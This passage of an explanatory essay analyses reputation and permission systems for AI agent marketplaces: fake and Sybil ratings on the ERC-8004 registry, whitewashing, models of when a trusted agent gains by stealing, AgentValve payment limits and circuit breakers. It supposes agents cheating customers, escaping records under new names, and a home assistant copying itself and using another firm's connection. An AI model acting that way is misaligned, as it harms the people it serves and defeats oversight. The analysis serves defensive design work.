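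An attacker can also exploit the same formula to sabotage an agent. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. The older draft of the standard would have blocked both attacks because it limited scores to between 0 and 100.

With a limit of 100, the owner needs more fake ratings:

number of fakes = n × (target − current average) / (maximum − target)

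For Agent B, that is 10 × 10 / 10, or ten ratings of 100. The limit slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, and many agents have so few ratings that the limit makes little difference. Among tags that use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer.

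A median is harder to move with one extreme value, because it depends on the middle rating and not on the total. Suppose all ten of Agent B's honest ratings are exactly 80:

| Fake ratings added | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One of 190 | 90 | 80 |
| Five of 100 | 86.7 | 80 |
| Nine of 100 | 89.5 | 80 |
| Ten of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

The rating of 190 does not change the median. But the owner can still raise the median to 90 with ten ratings of 100, the same number as for the average, and to 100 with one more. In general, an attacker has to control about half of the ratings to set the median at will, which is hard if fake ratings are expensive but easy if they are nearly free.

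A median can also be easy to manipulate when honest customers disagree. If five of them gave Agent B a 70 and the other five gave it a 90, its median would again be 80, but a single fake rating of 100 would raise it to 90.

### What a fake rating costs

A reviewer pays only the network's transaction fee. The median fee for one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues treat these figures as the median cost of manipulation because the typical agent needs one more high rating to reach 90. The ten fake ratings in the Agent B example would cost less than three cents on Base.

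They compare this with the money that agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The comparison is rough, because an agent's past payments don't measure the profit an attacker would make from a better score. The low median also shows that many of these agents had done little trade. But if agents start to sell forty-page translations through such a registry, attackers could gain more from fake ratings, while the fee may stay at a fraction of a cent.

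### Feedback without a purchase

A reviewer can attach a reference to a payment or a task, but the registry does not require or check these references. Xiong and colleagues found no payment proof or task link in 98.7 per cent of feedback on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and 100 per cent (rounded) on BSC.

Some reviewers may have bought something without mentioning it. To test this, the researchers looked for any payment by each reviewer on Base in the form that x402 uses for USDC, a dollar stablecoin. They counted payments to any recipient, not just the agent under review, but 93.8 per cent of reviewers had made no such payment.

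Those 93.8 per cent of reviewers may still be honest. They may have used a free service or paid in another way, and a program that checks whether an agent is online doesn't need to buy anything. In Liu's data, one automated reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records, almost all with tags for trust or for whether the agent was responding. The importer could use such checks to avoid a translator whose server was down, but not to find one that translates contracts well.

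Better evidence is technically possible but rare. *SoK* could parse the contents of 219 feedback files, and only two referred to a successful payment. Both concerned the same agent, and in both cases the reviewer had paid the agent's declared wallet. None of the 219 files identified the task, so even these two show only that a payment was made, not what the customer received for it.

### Finding fake reviewers by their first funder

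A new wallet can't pay a transaction fee until someone sends it some of the network's currency. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers with a common owner. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, and repeated this until they reached the original source. They flagged reviewers with the same source as a possible Sybil group. They also linked groups across networks when the same wallet had funded reviewers on more than one.

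| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test can flag innocent people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, so two strangers who bought their first coins there would have the same first funder. So would customers of a company that sets up and funds wallets for their agents. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts but do not mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets. Tracing payments back to their source makes this problem worse, because wallets several steps away from an exchange can also end up in one group.

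This difficulty may also affect the few records that cite a payment. On Base, the test flagged 713 of the 770 records that cite one, about the same share as among records that don't. But 669 of the 770 cite a code that leads to a real payment, so roughly 600 or more of the flagged records must do so too. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a payment reference doesn't indicate honest feedback, since a reviewer can enter anything in that field, including a reference to someone else's payment. But some of these reviewers could be real customers whose wallets a marketplace had funded. Nearly all the payments went into a single marketplace's escrow account, which makes it hard to match them to particular agents.

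The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than the funding alone. On BSC, one wallet funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about only 312 agents. These records make up about three-quarters of all feedback on the network, and 73 per cent of them gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one then made no further transactions. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave like this. The headline test would normally miss these 80 wallets because a smart contract funded them, so it has false negatives as well as false positives.

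However, coordinated feedback is not always self-promotion. On Ethereum, 81 per cent of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had some flagged feedback. Among those that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points, as one would expect if owners were buying good reviews. On BSC, flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Reviewers on Base also rated thousands of agents that had no registration file, which no buyer could have hired from the listing. Much of this activity looks like the work of software that rates agents indiscriminately.

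The motive hardly matters to the importer. If it ignored flagged reviewers, most rated agents on BSC and Base would have no score. If it included them, it would rely mostly on a few people's automated ratings. The exact percentages depend on a test that nobody has checked against known fakes, but feedback is clearly concentrated even without that test.

### Why other surveys report different totals

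Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. For the three largest networks, their figures look odd beside those from May:

| | Xiong and colleagues, 13 May | Jin and colleagues, 3 August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 |
| Agents on BSC | 90,145 | 238,206 |
| Agents on Base | 50,985 | 40,591 |
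| Feedback on Ethereum | 3,058 | 3,209 |
| Feedback on BSC | 29,444 | 11,705 |
| Feedback on Base | 122,798 | 418,959 |

Three of the six totals fell, although the ledger keeps every registration and feedback record. This is probably because the two teams used different sources. Xiong and colleagues read the entries directly from the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took the totals from a public registry service, which may omit some entries. The May and August figures therefore can't show how fast the registries grew. The difference also shows how easily an intermediary can affect what people see, even when the original data is public.

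The surveys agree on the broad picture. In August, BSC had 62 per cent of the agents but only 2 per cent of the feedback, while Base had 10 per cent of the agents and 79 per cent of the feedback. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little sign of working agents outside a small group. These findings cover the system's first months. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026) still listed the standard as a draft, so the standard's rules could change.

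### The designers' reply

ERC-8004 was designed to make feedback public in a common format, not to average all of it into a trust score. Its designers expected other people to build systems that rate the reviewers. The draft on Ethereum's site warns that a summary without a chosen list of reviewers is open to Sybil attacks. The live registry calculates a summary only if the caller supplies such a list. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual for a programming library, repeats this requirement for developers.

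This rule defends well against the attacks on the average. If the importer counted only five reviewers it already trusted, a million new wallets could not affect the result. But the registry also supplies a list of everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless developer could easily satisfy the rule by passing that list straight back, which would give no protection.

The reply is weaker on the other conditions. Choosing reviewers doesn't establish whether a 4 is out of five or a hundred, unless the reviewers have agreed on a scale, and it can't supply a missing proof of purchase. Xiong and colleagues add that the expected systems for rating reviewers do not yet exist. A small importer that has never bought a translation from an agent also has no trusted reviewers to list. EigenTrust has the same problem with its pre-trusted peers.

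### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and recommend six changes:

- Define one standard test of whether a registered agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and create one standard tag for overall quality.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed average, and cap each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base wrote 1,181 records about the same agent.
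- Require a reference to a settled payment or a verified task, or at least count feedback with and without such evidence separately.
- Make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute goes against it.
- Group reviewers by funder or by verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

They have not built or tested any of these. Fixed units and ranges look like the safest place to start, because they would block the rating of 190 without burdening honest reviewers. A payment requirement would help less than it seems to, because Agent A's owner could pay Agent A from a second wallet, leave a glowing review, and lose only the fees. It would also prevent honest users of free services from leaving feedback. Grouping reviewers by funder would carry the test's false positives into the standard, so thousands of strangers who used the same exchange might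 share one capped vote.

*Anduin* (2026) uses payments as evidence instead of free feedback. It models 66.1 million x402 payments over 157 days and judges a reputation system by how well the system predicts and how much an attacker would have to spend to mislead it. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much trust can flow to a cluster of fake identities. Both approaches accept that fake wallets will exist and try to make them less useful.

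### Who turns the entries into a score?

Several services already read the registry and publish their own summaries. They don't follow the same rules.

Quicknode runs a website for browsing the registry and bases its feedback score only on ratings between 0 and 100 that carry a tag from its approved list and that the reviewer has not revoked. It would discard the rating of 190, but these rules alone would not exclude ten fake ratings of 100 with an approved tag. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* specifies an average score and the number of ratings. Helixa, which scores agents on Base, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own "Cred Score", according to Xiong and colleagues.

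Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) is much stricter. Clicks Protocol keeps a set of trusted reviewers and specifies the format of their feedback. It may cap or ignore any other feedback, or move the rated agent into its "COLD" tier. Ten fake customers would then have little or no effect on Agent B's score, but the same would be true of ten real customers whom Clicks Protocol had not approved. If it ever demoted agents because of badly formatted feedback from outsiders, a rival could submit such feedback to get an agent demoted.

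Agent B could therefore have several different scores based on the same entries, and the importer would have to choose which service to believe. These services are, in effect, rating bodies. The blockchain only stores the record. Someone still has to decide whether a reviewer is a real customer, which reviewers should count and how to combine their ratings, and the importer has to trust whoever makes those decisions. The importer does gain some independence, because it can take the same entries to another service if it loses confidence in one.

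## Can reputation discipline an agent that can change its identity?

A scoring service can score only the name an agent presents, so an agent can escape a bad record by starting again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. A bad record therefore deters an agent only if the agent expects to need its old name again.

### Why cheap names hurt honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a market loses when people can change their names for free. In the August 1999 version of their model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up what every name has done. After each round, a fixed share of players, α, leaves for good and is replaced by newcomers.

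The threat of being cheated in return keeps players honest if their names are permanent, as it does with the merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model. A player that can freely change its name escapes this threat, because it can cheat, take the profit and return under a new name, and others will treat it as well as any newcomer.

The market can restore most of the cooperation by making newcomers pay dues. In some rounds, established players cheat the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers put up with it. Suppose a tenth of players leave after each round. A player that cheats and comes back under a new name then faces this calculation:

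- It gains 1 from cheating.
- It has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the market next round.
- If newcomers owe dues in that round, returning as one costs it 1.9 on average. It loses 2 if it meets an established player. If it meets another newcomer it loses 1, because it can no longer collect dues.
- Cheating stops paying if newcomers owe dues with a probability of at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58 per cent.

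An honest newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first round and can expect to recover half of that later by collecting dues from others. The net loss is 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 out of lifetime earnings of 10. This loss falls mostly on players who leave early, and one that stays for a single round loses slightly on average.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than distrusting every newcomer. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated, for example, helps little because somebody slips up in almost every round. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average loss is α/(2 − α), which is about 5 per cent when a tenth leave and 14 per cent when a quarter do. Turnover could be high among agents that people start and discard freely.

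A newcomer's dues can take several forms. When people traded game cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. Agent C, the translator with no history, could accept payment only after the importer had checked its work, or offer a discount. Friedman and Resnick find that such transfers waste less than starting newcomers on small jobs, because a discount at least benefits the buyer, while work withheld from a newcomer is lost to both sides. But their model assumes that everyone can do good work if they choose to. Agent C may be bad at Portuguese, and a small trial job, such as translating a restaurant menu, would protect the importer from that better than a discount would.

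### When does cheating pay?

Here is a simplified illustration. An agent earns 10 a period and has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values income one period away at 0.9 of income today. If it steals from a customer, it loses five periods of income, starting with the current one, while it builds up a new name. It forfeits:

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) ≈ 41

The agent therefore gains by cheating when it can take more than 41 plus the cost of resetting its identity and any stake it would lose. If it could never come back, it would forfeit 100, so the chance to return under a new name removes more than half of the deterrent.

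Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli develop this comparison into a full model in *Tempting the Agent*. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's standing. F, its reputation level, measures how good its ratings are. M, the maturity of its record, measures how much evidence supports those ratings, with recent evidence counting for more. The value of the activity that customers entrust to the agent, v(F, M), rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero, so an agent with a perfect score but almost no history attracts little business.

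In each period the agent either works honestly and chooses how much to spend on quality, or takes what it can and restarts from a worse position. It cheats when:

(θ − k)v − R + βV(restart) > (f − ak)v − c(q) + βV(continue)

- θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can take, and f is the share it earns as an honest fee.
- k is the stake as a share of the entrusted value, and a is the cost per period of tying up each unit of stake.
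- R is the reset cost, which covers a new identity and the effort of winning back business.
- c(q) is the cost of work of quality q. The agent picks the most profitable quality.
- β is the discount factor, and V is the value of the agent's future from a given position.

The left side is what the agent can take now, minus the lost stake and the reset cost, plus the value of starting again. The right side is today's honest profit plus the value of carrying on.

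### Why a good reputation is also a temptation

A better reputation raises both sides of that comparison. The agent has more future business to lose, but it can also take more of its customers' money. In the simplest case, where there is no stake and each job barely changes the agent's standing, temptation grows with reputation if θ exceeds f/(1 − β), the value of earning the fee on the same business forever.

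In Gatta and colleagues' standard settings, an agent can steal 70 per cent of the value it handles or earn a 6 per cent fee by acting honestly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of honest fees is 60 per cent of that value, less than the agent could steal, so a better reputation makes stealing more attractive. With a factor of 0.95, the total rises to 120 per cent, and reputation disciplines the agent.

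The next table applies the paper's formula to these settings, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reset cost of 0.05. The maximum volume of business is 1, and a new identity starts with 0.01. The stake is 10 per cent of the entrusted value, and tying it up costs 3 per cent of the stake per period.

| Entrusted activity (v) | Steal, no stake | Stay honest, no stake | Steal, with stake | Stay honest, with stake |
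|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.315 | 0.342 |
| 1.0 | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.570 |

Without a stake, the small agent stays honest and the two larger ones steal, because the reset cost is fixed and matters less to an agent that handles more money. The switch comes at about 0.45, which an agent with perfect ratings reaches with only a fifth of the maximum maturity. A customer who took a long, excellent record as proof of safety would be wrong about the agents that hold the most money. The 10 per cent stake keeps all three honest, but an agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61 per cent.

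These settings are assumptions, not estimates from a real market. They fit an agent that moves a company's money for a small commission better than they fit a translator. A translator paid in advance keeps the full price whether it works well or badly, so by cheating it saves only the cost of doing the job properly. Reputation should therefore work better on translators, if customers notice bad translations.

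Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels, and measured the share of the grid where cheating pays. Larger stakes and a higher discount factor generally shrank that share. The simple formula matched the full solution almost exactly when new evidence moved an agent's standing by 0.1 per cent of the gap each period. As this rate rose to 1, 10 and 20 per cent, the match got worse and temptation no longer moved in one direction everywhere. A Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 has a rate of roughly 10 per cent, so the simple formula is a poor guide to such scores.

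The model also compares two outcomes for an agent caught cheating: keeping its name with a lower score, or having to start again with almost nothing. Cheating is more attractive to an established agent if it can keep its name, because the theft then counts as just one more bad rating. Agent A, with 2,970 good jobs out of 3,000, would have a Beta score of 0.99 both before and after a theft. The computed results generally agreed with this. A record keeper should therefore cancel the record of an agent it has proved to be a thief, rather than average the theft into the score.

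Each version of the model imposes one of the two outcomes, but a real agent could choose whichever left it better off. Cancelling a record therefore deters theft only if a new name is worth little, which is the case when buyers distrust all newcomers.

### What a stake costs

Unlike a bad rating, a lost stake hurts an agent that never plans to come back. But honest agents have to tie up money too. If the cost of doing so, a, is greater than 1 − β, holding a unit of stake forever costs the agent more than losing it once. Raising the stake can then make the busiest agents more tempted to cheat. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the simple case, raising the stake never makes an honest agent cheat as long as a is smaller than the fee. They leave larger values of a to later work.

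A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Each extra customer requires more stake and so brings in less profit, which gives the agent less reason to spend money improving its ratings. Gatta and colleagues derive this for an agent that is always honest. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it or staking an asset that has few other uses.

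In the model, a cheat loses its stake automatically, but in practice somebody has to decide that it cheated. When De Rossi and colleagues put ERC-8004 up for discussion on an Ethereum forum, one commenter replied that a bond without a way to verify work and settle disputes would not provide enough security for most applications. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose leaving the decision to an independent AI overseer. If the importer claimed that Agent B had reversed the liability clause, this overseer would have to read both versions of the contract correctly before it took Agent B's money.

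*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents pledge their reputation as collateral, which would help agents without savings. But the pledge could not compensate the importer, and it would do little to deter an agent that was about to abandon its name, because that agent would give up its reputation anyway. The proposal also lets agents create an identifier as soon as they start running.

### What should the record follow?

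A trust record helps a buyer predict an agent's work, and it gives the agent a reason to behave. For prediction, the record should follow whatever determines the quality of the work, such as the model, its instructions and its tools. For deterrence, it should follow whoever profits from cheating. These can come apart when someone sells, upgrades or copies an agent:

| The record follows | After a sale | After a change of model | With several copies |
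|---|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic key | The buyer inherits it | It stays the same | Each new key starts a new record |
| A model version | It stays the same | A new record starts | All users of that model share it |
| The operator, who runs the agent | The new operator's record applies | It stays the same | Copies under one operator share it |
| The legal owner, who is liable | The new owner's record applies | It stays the same | Copies under one owner share it |

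A cryptographic key is the easiest identifier to use, because an agent can prove that it holds one without revealing anything about its owner. But one owner can hold many keys and sell any of them, as with ERC-8004 tokens.

#### Selling an identity

A market in identities can attract the wrong buyers. In the table of payoffs above, the largest identity without a stake is worth 0.600 to someone who will run it honestly and 0.655 to someone who will steal, so the thief can outbid the honest buyer. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones, and customers can still learn something from a name, but less than before.

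A ban on sales would be hard to enforce because an owner could hand over the key in private or sell the whole company that holds it. Requiring disclosure looks more practical. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed type of company, the A-corp, that would have to name its human owners and publicly record any change of ownership. A record keeper could then show which ratings an agent earned under each owner.

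#### Changing the model behind a name

In the same forum discussion of ERC-8004, a developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover its language model, even though changing the model can greatly change how the agent behaves. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model could have validators confirm it, and that other services could rely on reputation. But reputation scores react slowly to such a change. Suppose Agent B, with 36 good jobs out of 40, switches to a cheaper model that fails half the time. After ten more jobs, its Beta score without forgetting would still be 0.81.

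*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent remains the same agent when its model changes, because its identity, memory and own software carry over. That makes sense for a personal assistant that should remember its user, and for liability, since a firm should not escape a complaint by upgrading its software. But it does not show that ratings earned with the old model still predict the quality of the agent's work.

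*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for whether an agent's behaviour has changed after a model switch. An independent model scores the agent's outputs from before and after the switch, along with repeated runs of the original agent. If the old and new versions differ by more than the repeated runs do, the agent has drifted. A record keeper could run both versions of a translator on the same sample contracts and start a new quality record if the results differed too much.

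Passing such a test would not prove who runs the agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether agents keep to a declared identity, and treats proof that two runs belong to the same principal as a separate question. An impostor could imitate Agent B's style, and the real owner could change that style completely.

#### Copying an agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later, investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the plan.

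The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

Copies can also weaken the deterrent. Suppose an owner runs ten agents like the one in the simplified illustration. If each has its own record, the owner can steal with one and lose only 41. If they share a record and all lose five periods of income, the owner loses about 410. A shared record is also a reasonable guide to quality if the copies have the same model, instructions and tools. But an attacker who hijacked one copy could ruin the reputation of all ten.

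#### Binding an agent to a legal owner

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes requiring every agent's key to be tied to a verified legal owner before the agent can enter a market. The rule would also cover agents that other agents help to create, so an owner could not avoid it by having one agent launch another.

Arbel and colleagues go further by proposing the A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a disloyal one could waste the company's money and computing power. Badly run companies would go broke, and the survivors would respond to fines much as a single agent would.

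Nobody has tested whether AIs would organise themselves this way. The link to a human owner is easier to defend because it does not depend on how the AIs behave. But an owner might create several A-corps with few assets and abandon them one by one, so buyers would need to search the records by owner as well as by company.

A sensible record would have two linked parts. One would list complaints, unpaid debts and proven thefts under the agent's legal owner, and the other would list ratings of the work under the particular version of the agent that did it.

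### Comparing the remedies

An entry fee turns dues into an explicit payment. It needs no judge, because everybody pays whether or not they misbehave. But people differ in how much they can afford. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with poor players and wealthy ones, who care only a hundredth as much about each unit of money. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating once and paying to return. A poor player earns only 10 over a lifetime, so this fee would shut poor players out. Dividing the fees among existing players would return some of the money, but not to those who stay briefly.

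A stake is easier on honest newcomers because they get it back, but they still need the money at the start. Verifying who owns an agent costs them less and makes it harder to return under a new name, but they give up privacy, and whoever runs the directory can keep them out.

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise, the once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym. A trusted intermediary checks a person's real identity and issues only one pseudonym per person for a given area of activity. To keep the link secret, they use a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which they compare to signing an envelope with carbon paper inside:

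1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper.
2. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and confirms that this person has not applied before.
3. It signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
4. The applicant opens the envelope and has a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

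The intermediary could still guess the link by watching which new pseudonym appeared just after it signed, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. Someone could also borrow other people's identities to get more pseudonyms. A pseudonym that covered a wide area, such as all online trade, would make a bad record hard to escape, but it would also let observers connect everything a person did there. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to each owner, because an owner could get around a limit of one per agent by creating more agents.

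| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Effect on privacy | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Poor terms at first | None | Those who stay only briefly |
| Entry fee | A payment it does not get back | Depends on how it pays | Those with little money |
| Stake | Money tied up, and the risk of a wrong ruling | Depends on how it pays | Those without savings |
| Verified owner | An identity check | The directory knows who owns the agent | Those who cannot or will not prove who they are |
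| One pseudonym per owner | An identity check | The intermediary knows the person but not the pseudonym | Those who cannot prove who they are |

A pseudonym that its owner cannot replace would probably be enough for a restaurant menu, since the owner would have a reputation to protect and the importer would have little to lose. A pseudonym would be a poor choice for the supply contract, because the importer would not know whom to sue. Verifying the owner's identity would fix that, and a modest stake could pay for part of the damage without a lawsuit.

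## How does a trust record become credit or permission?

Even when the importer knows who owns a translation agent, it has to decide how much money to risk and which files the agent may open. Paying any agent with a score above 90 would not limit the loss, because the payment could be $5 or $50,000. The agent may also not have earned its score. Xiong and colleagues found that a single fake rating, for less than six cents, could lift the typical rated agent in ERC-8004 past 90.

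A cap on each agent does not limit the total loss. If the importer risks at most $10 on any agent scoring above 90, an attacker with a thousand fake agents above that score can still take $10,000. An overall budget would limit the loss, but honest suppliers and fake agents would draw on the same money.

### How AgentValve limits payments

*AgentValve*, a paper from October 2026, replaces the score with a network of limits. Each link runs from one agent to another and has a capacity, which is the value that can be at risk across it at one time. Buyers do not enter this figure themselves. Capacity comes from three sources:

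- At launch, the system gives a few agents that everyone has to trust, called TrustRoots, links of fixed capacity to other agents.
- A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity.
- When a buyer pays a seller and then leaves positive feedback, the buyer's link to that seller grows by the amount it paid.

The total an importer has paid for work it approved is therefore treated as the exposure it accepts. This measure is rough, because five satisfactory jobs at $20 would create a $100 link even if the importer never wanted to risk $100 at once.

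To make a payment, the buyer needs one or more paths of links that lead to the seller. Software outside the blockchain looks for them, and a smart contract then checks that:

- the links exist and no path is longer than a set maximum;
- the amounts sent along the paths add up to the price;
- every link has enough free capacity for all the paths that use it.

If the payment passes, the contract sends the money and reserves capacity on every link in the same step, so two payments cannot rely on the same capacity. Suppose the importer has never dealt with Agent B, but has a link of 30 to a law firm's agent, which has a link of 20 to Agent B. The importer can pay Agent B up to 20. If it pays 15, the free capacity changes as follows:

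| | Importer to law firm | Law firm to Agent B | Importer to Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 30 | 20 | No link |
| Awaiting feedback | 15 | 5 | No link |
| After positive feedback | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| After neutral or no feedback | 30 | 20 | No link |
| After negative feedback | 15 | 5 | No link |

A complaint permanently removes capacity from every link in the path, including the importer's link to the law firm, which in effect vouched for Agent B. The importer does not get its money back, because Agent B received the payment at the start.

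### Why a thousand fakes can draw only 10

Suppose the importer has a link of 6 to Agent A and the law firm has one of 4. No other honest agent has a link to Agent A or to anything else its owner controls. The owner creates a thousand fake translators and gives Agent A a link of 1,000 to each. Those links add up to a million units of capacity, but every path from an honest buyer to a fake crosses the link of 6 or the link of 4. Honest buyers together can therefore have at most 10 at risk at any moment, whether they pay one fake or all thousand.

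The general result is:

honest agents' exposure ≤ total capacity of links from honest to dishonest agents

The limit holds because each payment from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller reserves at least its own value on the links between the two groups, and the contract never reserves the same capacity twice. Adding identities or links within the dishonest group does not change the links between the groups, so it cannot raise the limit.

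In a test with 10,000 fake identities, two rules that based payments on public ratings or reported sales allowed 10,000 times as much exposure as they did with one identity, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. The test confirms that the software does what the proof requires, but it is not evidence about real fraud.

The limit also applies only at any one time. If the importer pays Agent A 6 for a bad translation and does not notice, the contract eventually treats the importer's silence as neutral feedback and frees the capacity. Ten such jobs would cost the importer 60 through a link of 6. If the importer mistakenly approved the first job, the link would grow to 12, and approving a second at the same price would raise it to 18. The paper acknowledges that losses can add up. A longer deadline for feedback would give buyers more time to find mistakes, but it would also keep capacity reserved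 for longer.

### What it costs to join and to pay

Agent C, the translator with no history, would have to pay a $50 fee before it could receive a $50 payment through a TrustRoot. Its first job would at best cover the fee. After that it could reuse the $50 of capacity, and each satisfied customer would add a direct link. A thief would pay the same fee, so it would gain nothing from a single theft that the victim reported. A new buyer needs no connections and pays no such fee, but it can start only with sellers that have a link from a TrustRoot.

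At the prices the paper assumes, registering and joining would add 6 to 28 cents in transaction fees. A payment over one direct link would cost 4 to 21 cents, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A payment over one path of eight links would cost 11 to 56 cents, and one over eight separate paths of that length would cost $0.67 to $3.36. Feedback would add a few cents. The cheapest case, a direct link, could be common, since 87 per cent of the past transfers in the paper's data were between owners who had dealt with each other before.

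A more serious obstacle is that few agents are connected. The paper's main test used a network of Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents from 29 January to 2 August 2026. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and the typical link could carry about $12, too little for a forty-page translation. Fewer than 2 per cent of possible buyer–seller pairs had any path between them, even though the test counted every past transfer as a satisfactory purchase.

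The researchers also tried 100 payments of about $12 or less between owners who were connected by a path. Half went through when the system allowed up to eight paths of up to ten links. Of the 50 that failed, 44 were too large for the network to carry by any route. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all 100 went through. AgentValve could work in a busy market, but today it would refuse most honest strangers.

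### Permissions that grow with the record

A limit on payments does not cover the damage an agent can do with access to files or accounts. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent's record also determines what it may do. An agent with a weak record would face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong record would work with little intervention.

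Permission also depends on the stakes of the task. For routine work that someone can undo, a score above a threshold could give an agent standing permission. For work in health care or critical infrastructure, no score would be enough. The agent would get access only for the task at hand, and a person or an outside body might have to approve it. An agent that hired another for part of a job could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Agent B could let its terminology agent read the glossary, for example, but not the importer's bank details.

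The importer might let Agent C translate a menu for up to $20, with a person checking the translation, and let Agent B open the contract folder on its own. These examples are illustrative, because Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and have not tested the scheme. They warn that people who receive too many approval requests will start approving them without looking, so required oversight could become a formality for the agents that need it most.

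Graduated authority has two of the same problems as scores. A thousand fake newcomers could each use the newcomer's cap, so a buyer would also need a combined limit for agents it cannot tell apart. A strong record also gives an agent access to more that it could steal, and in Gatta and colleagues' model of reputation this can tempt an established agent to cheat.

### What a false accusation can do

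Tomašev and colleagues propose withdrawing permissions automatically. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, or monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" would cancel its access and that of the agents it had delegated to. This is a good response when someone has hijacked the agent, but a poor one when a false report about the agent caused the alarm.

Suppose nine in ten of Agent B's jobs go well, and the record keeper uses the Beta method with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Agent B's score is then about 0.83. A rival buys three cheap translations from Agent B and falsely reports that all three failed, which lowers the score to about 0.63. If the circuit breaker trips when the score falls by 0.15, it trips on the third report.

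Agent B is halfway through the importer's contract when it loses access to the file. The terminology agent, which nobody has accused of anything, also loses access because its permission came from Agent B. The importer probably misses its evening deadline. If the agents had been moving money between accounts, stopping halfway might have done more harm than letting them finish.

A formula without forgetting would react more slowly, which would help Agent B. The same three complaints would lower its score only from 0.88 to 0.82, but a hijacked agent's score would fall just as slowly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest damping changes in reputation so that one failure does not set off a cascade of reassignments, which has the same trade-off. They would also require a buyer to post a bond to dispute a job, but the circuit breaker could cut Agent B off before anyone ruled on the dispute.

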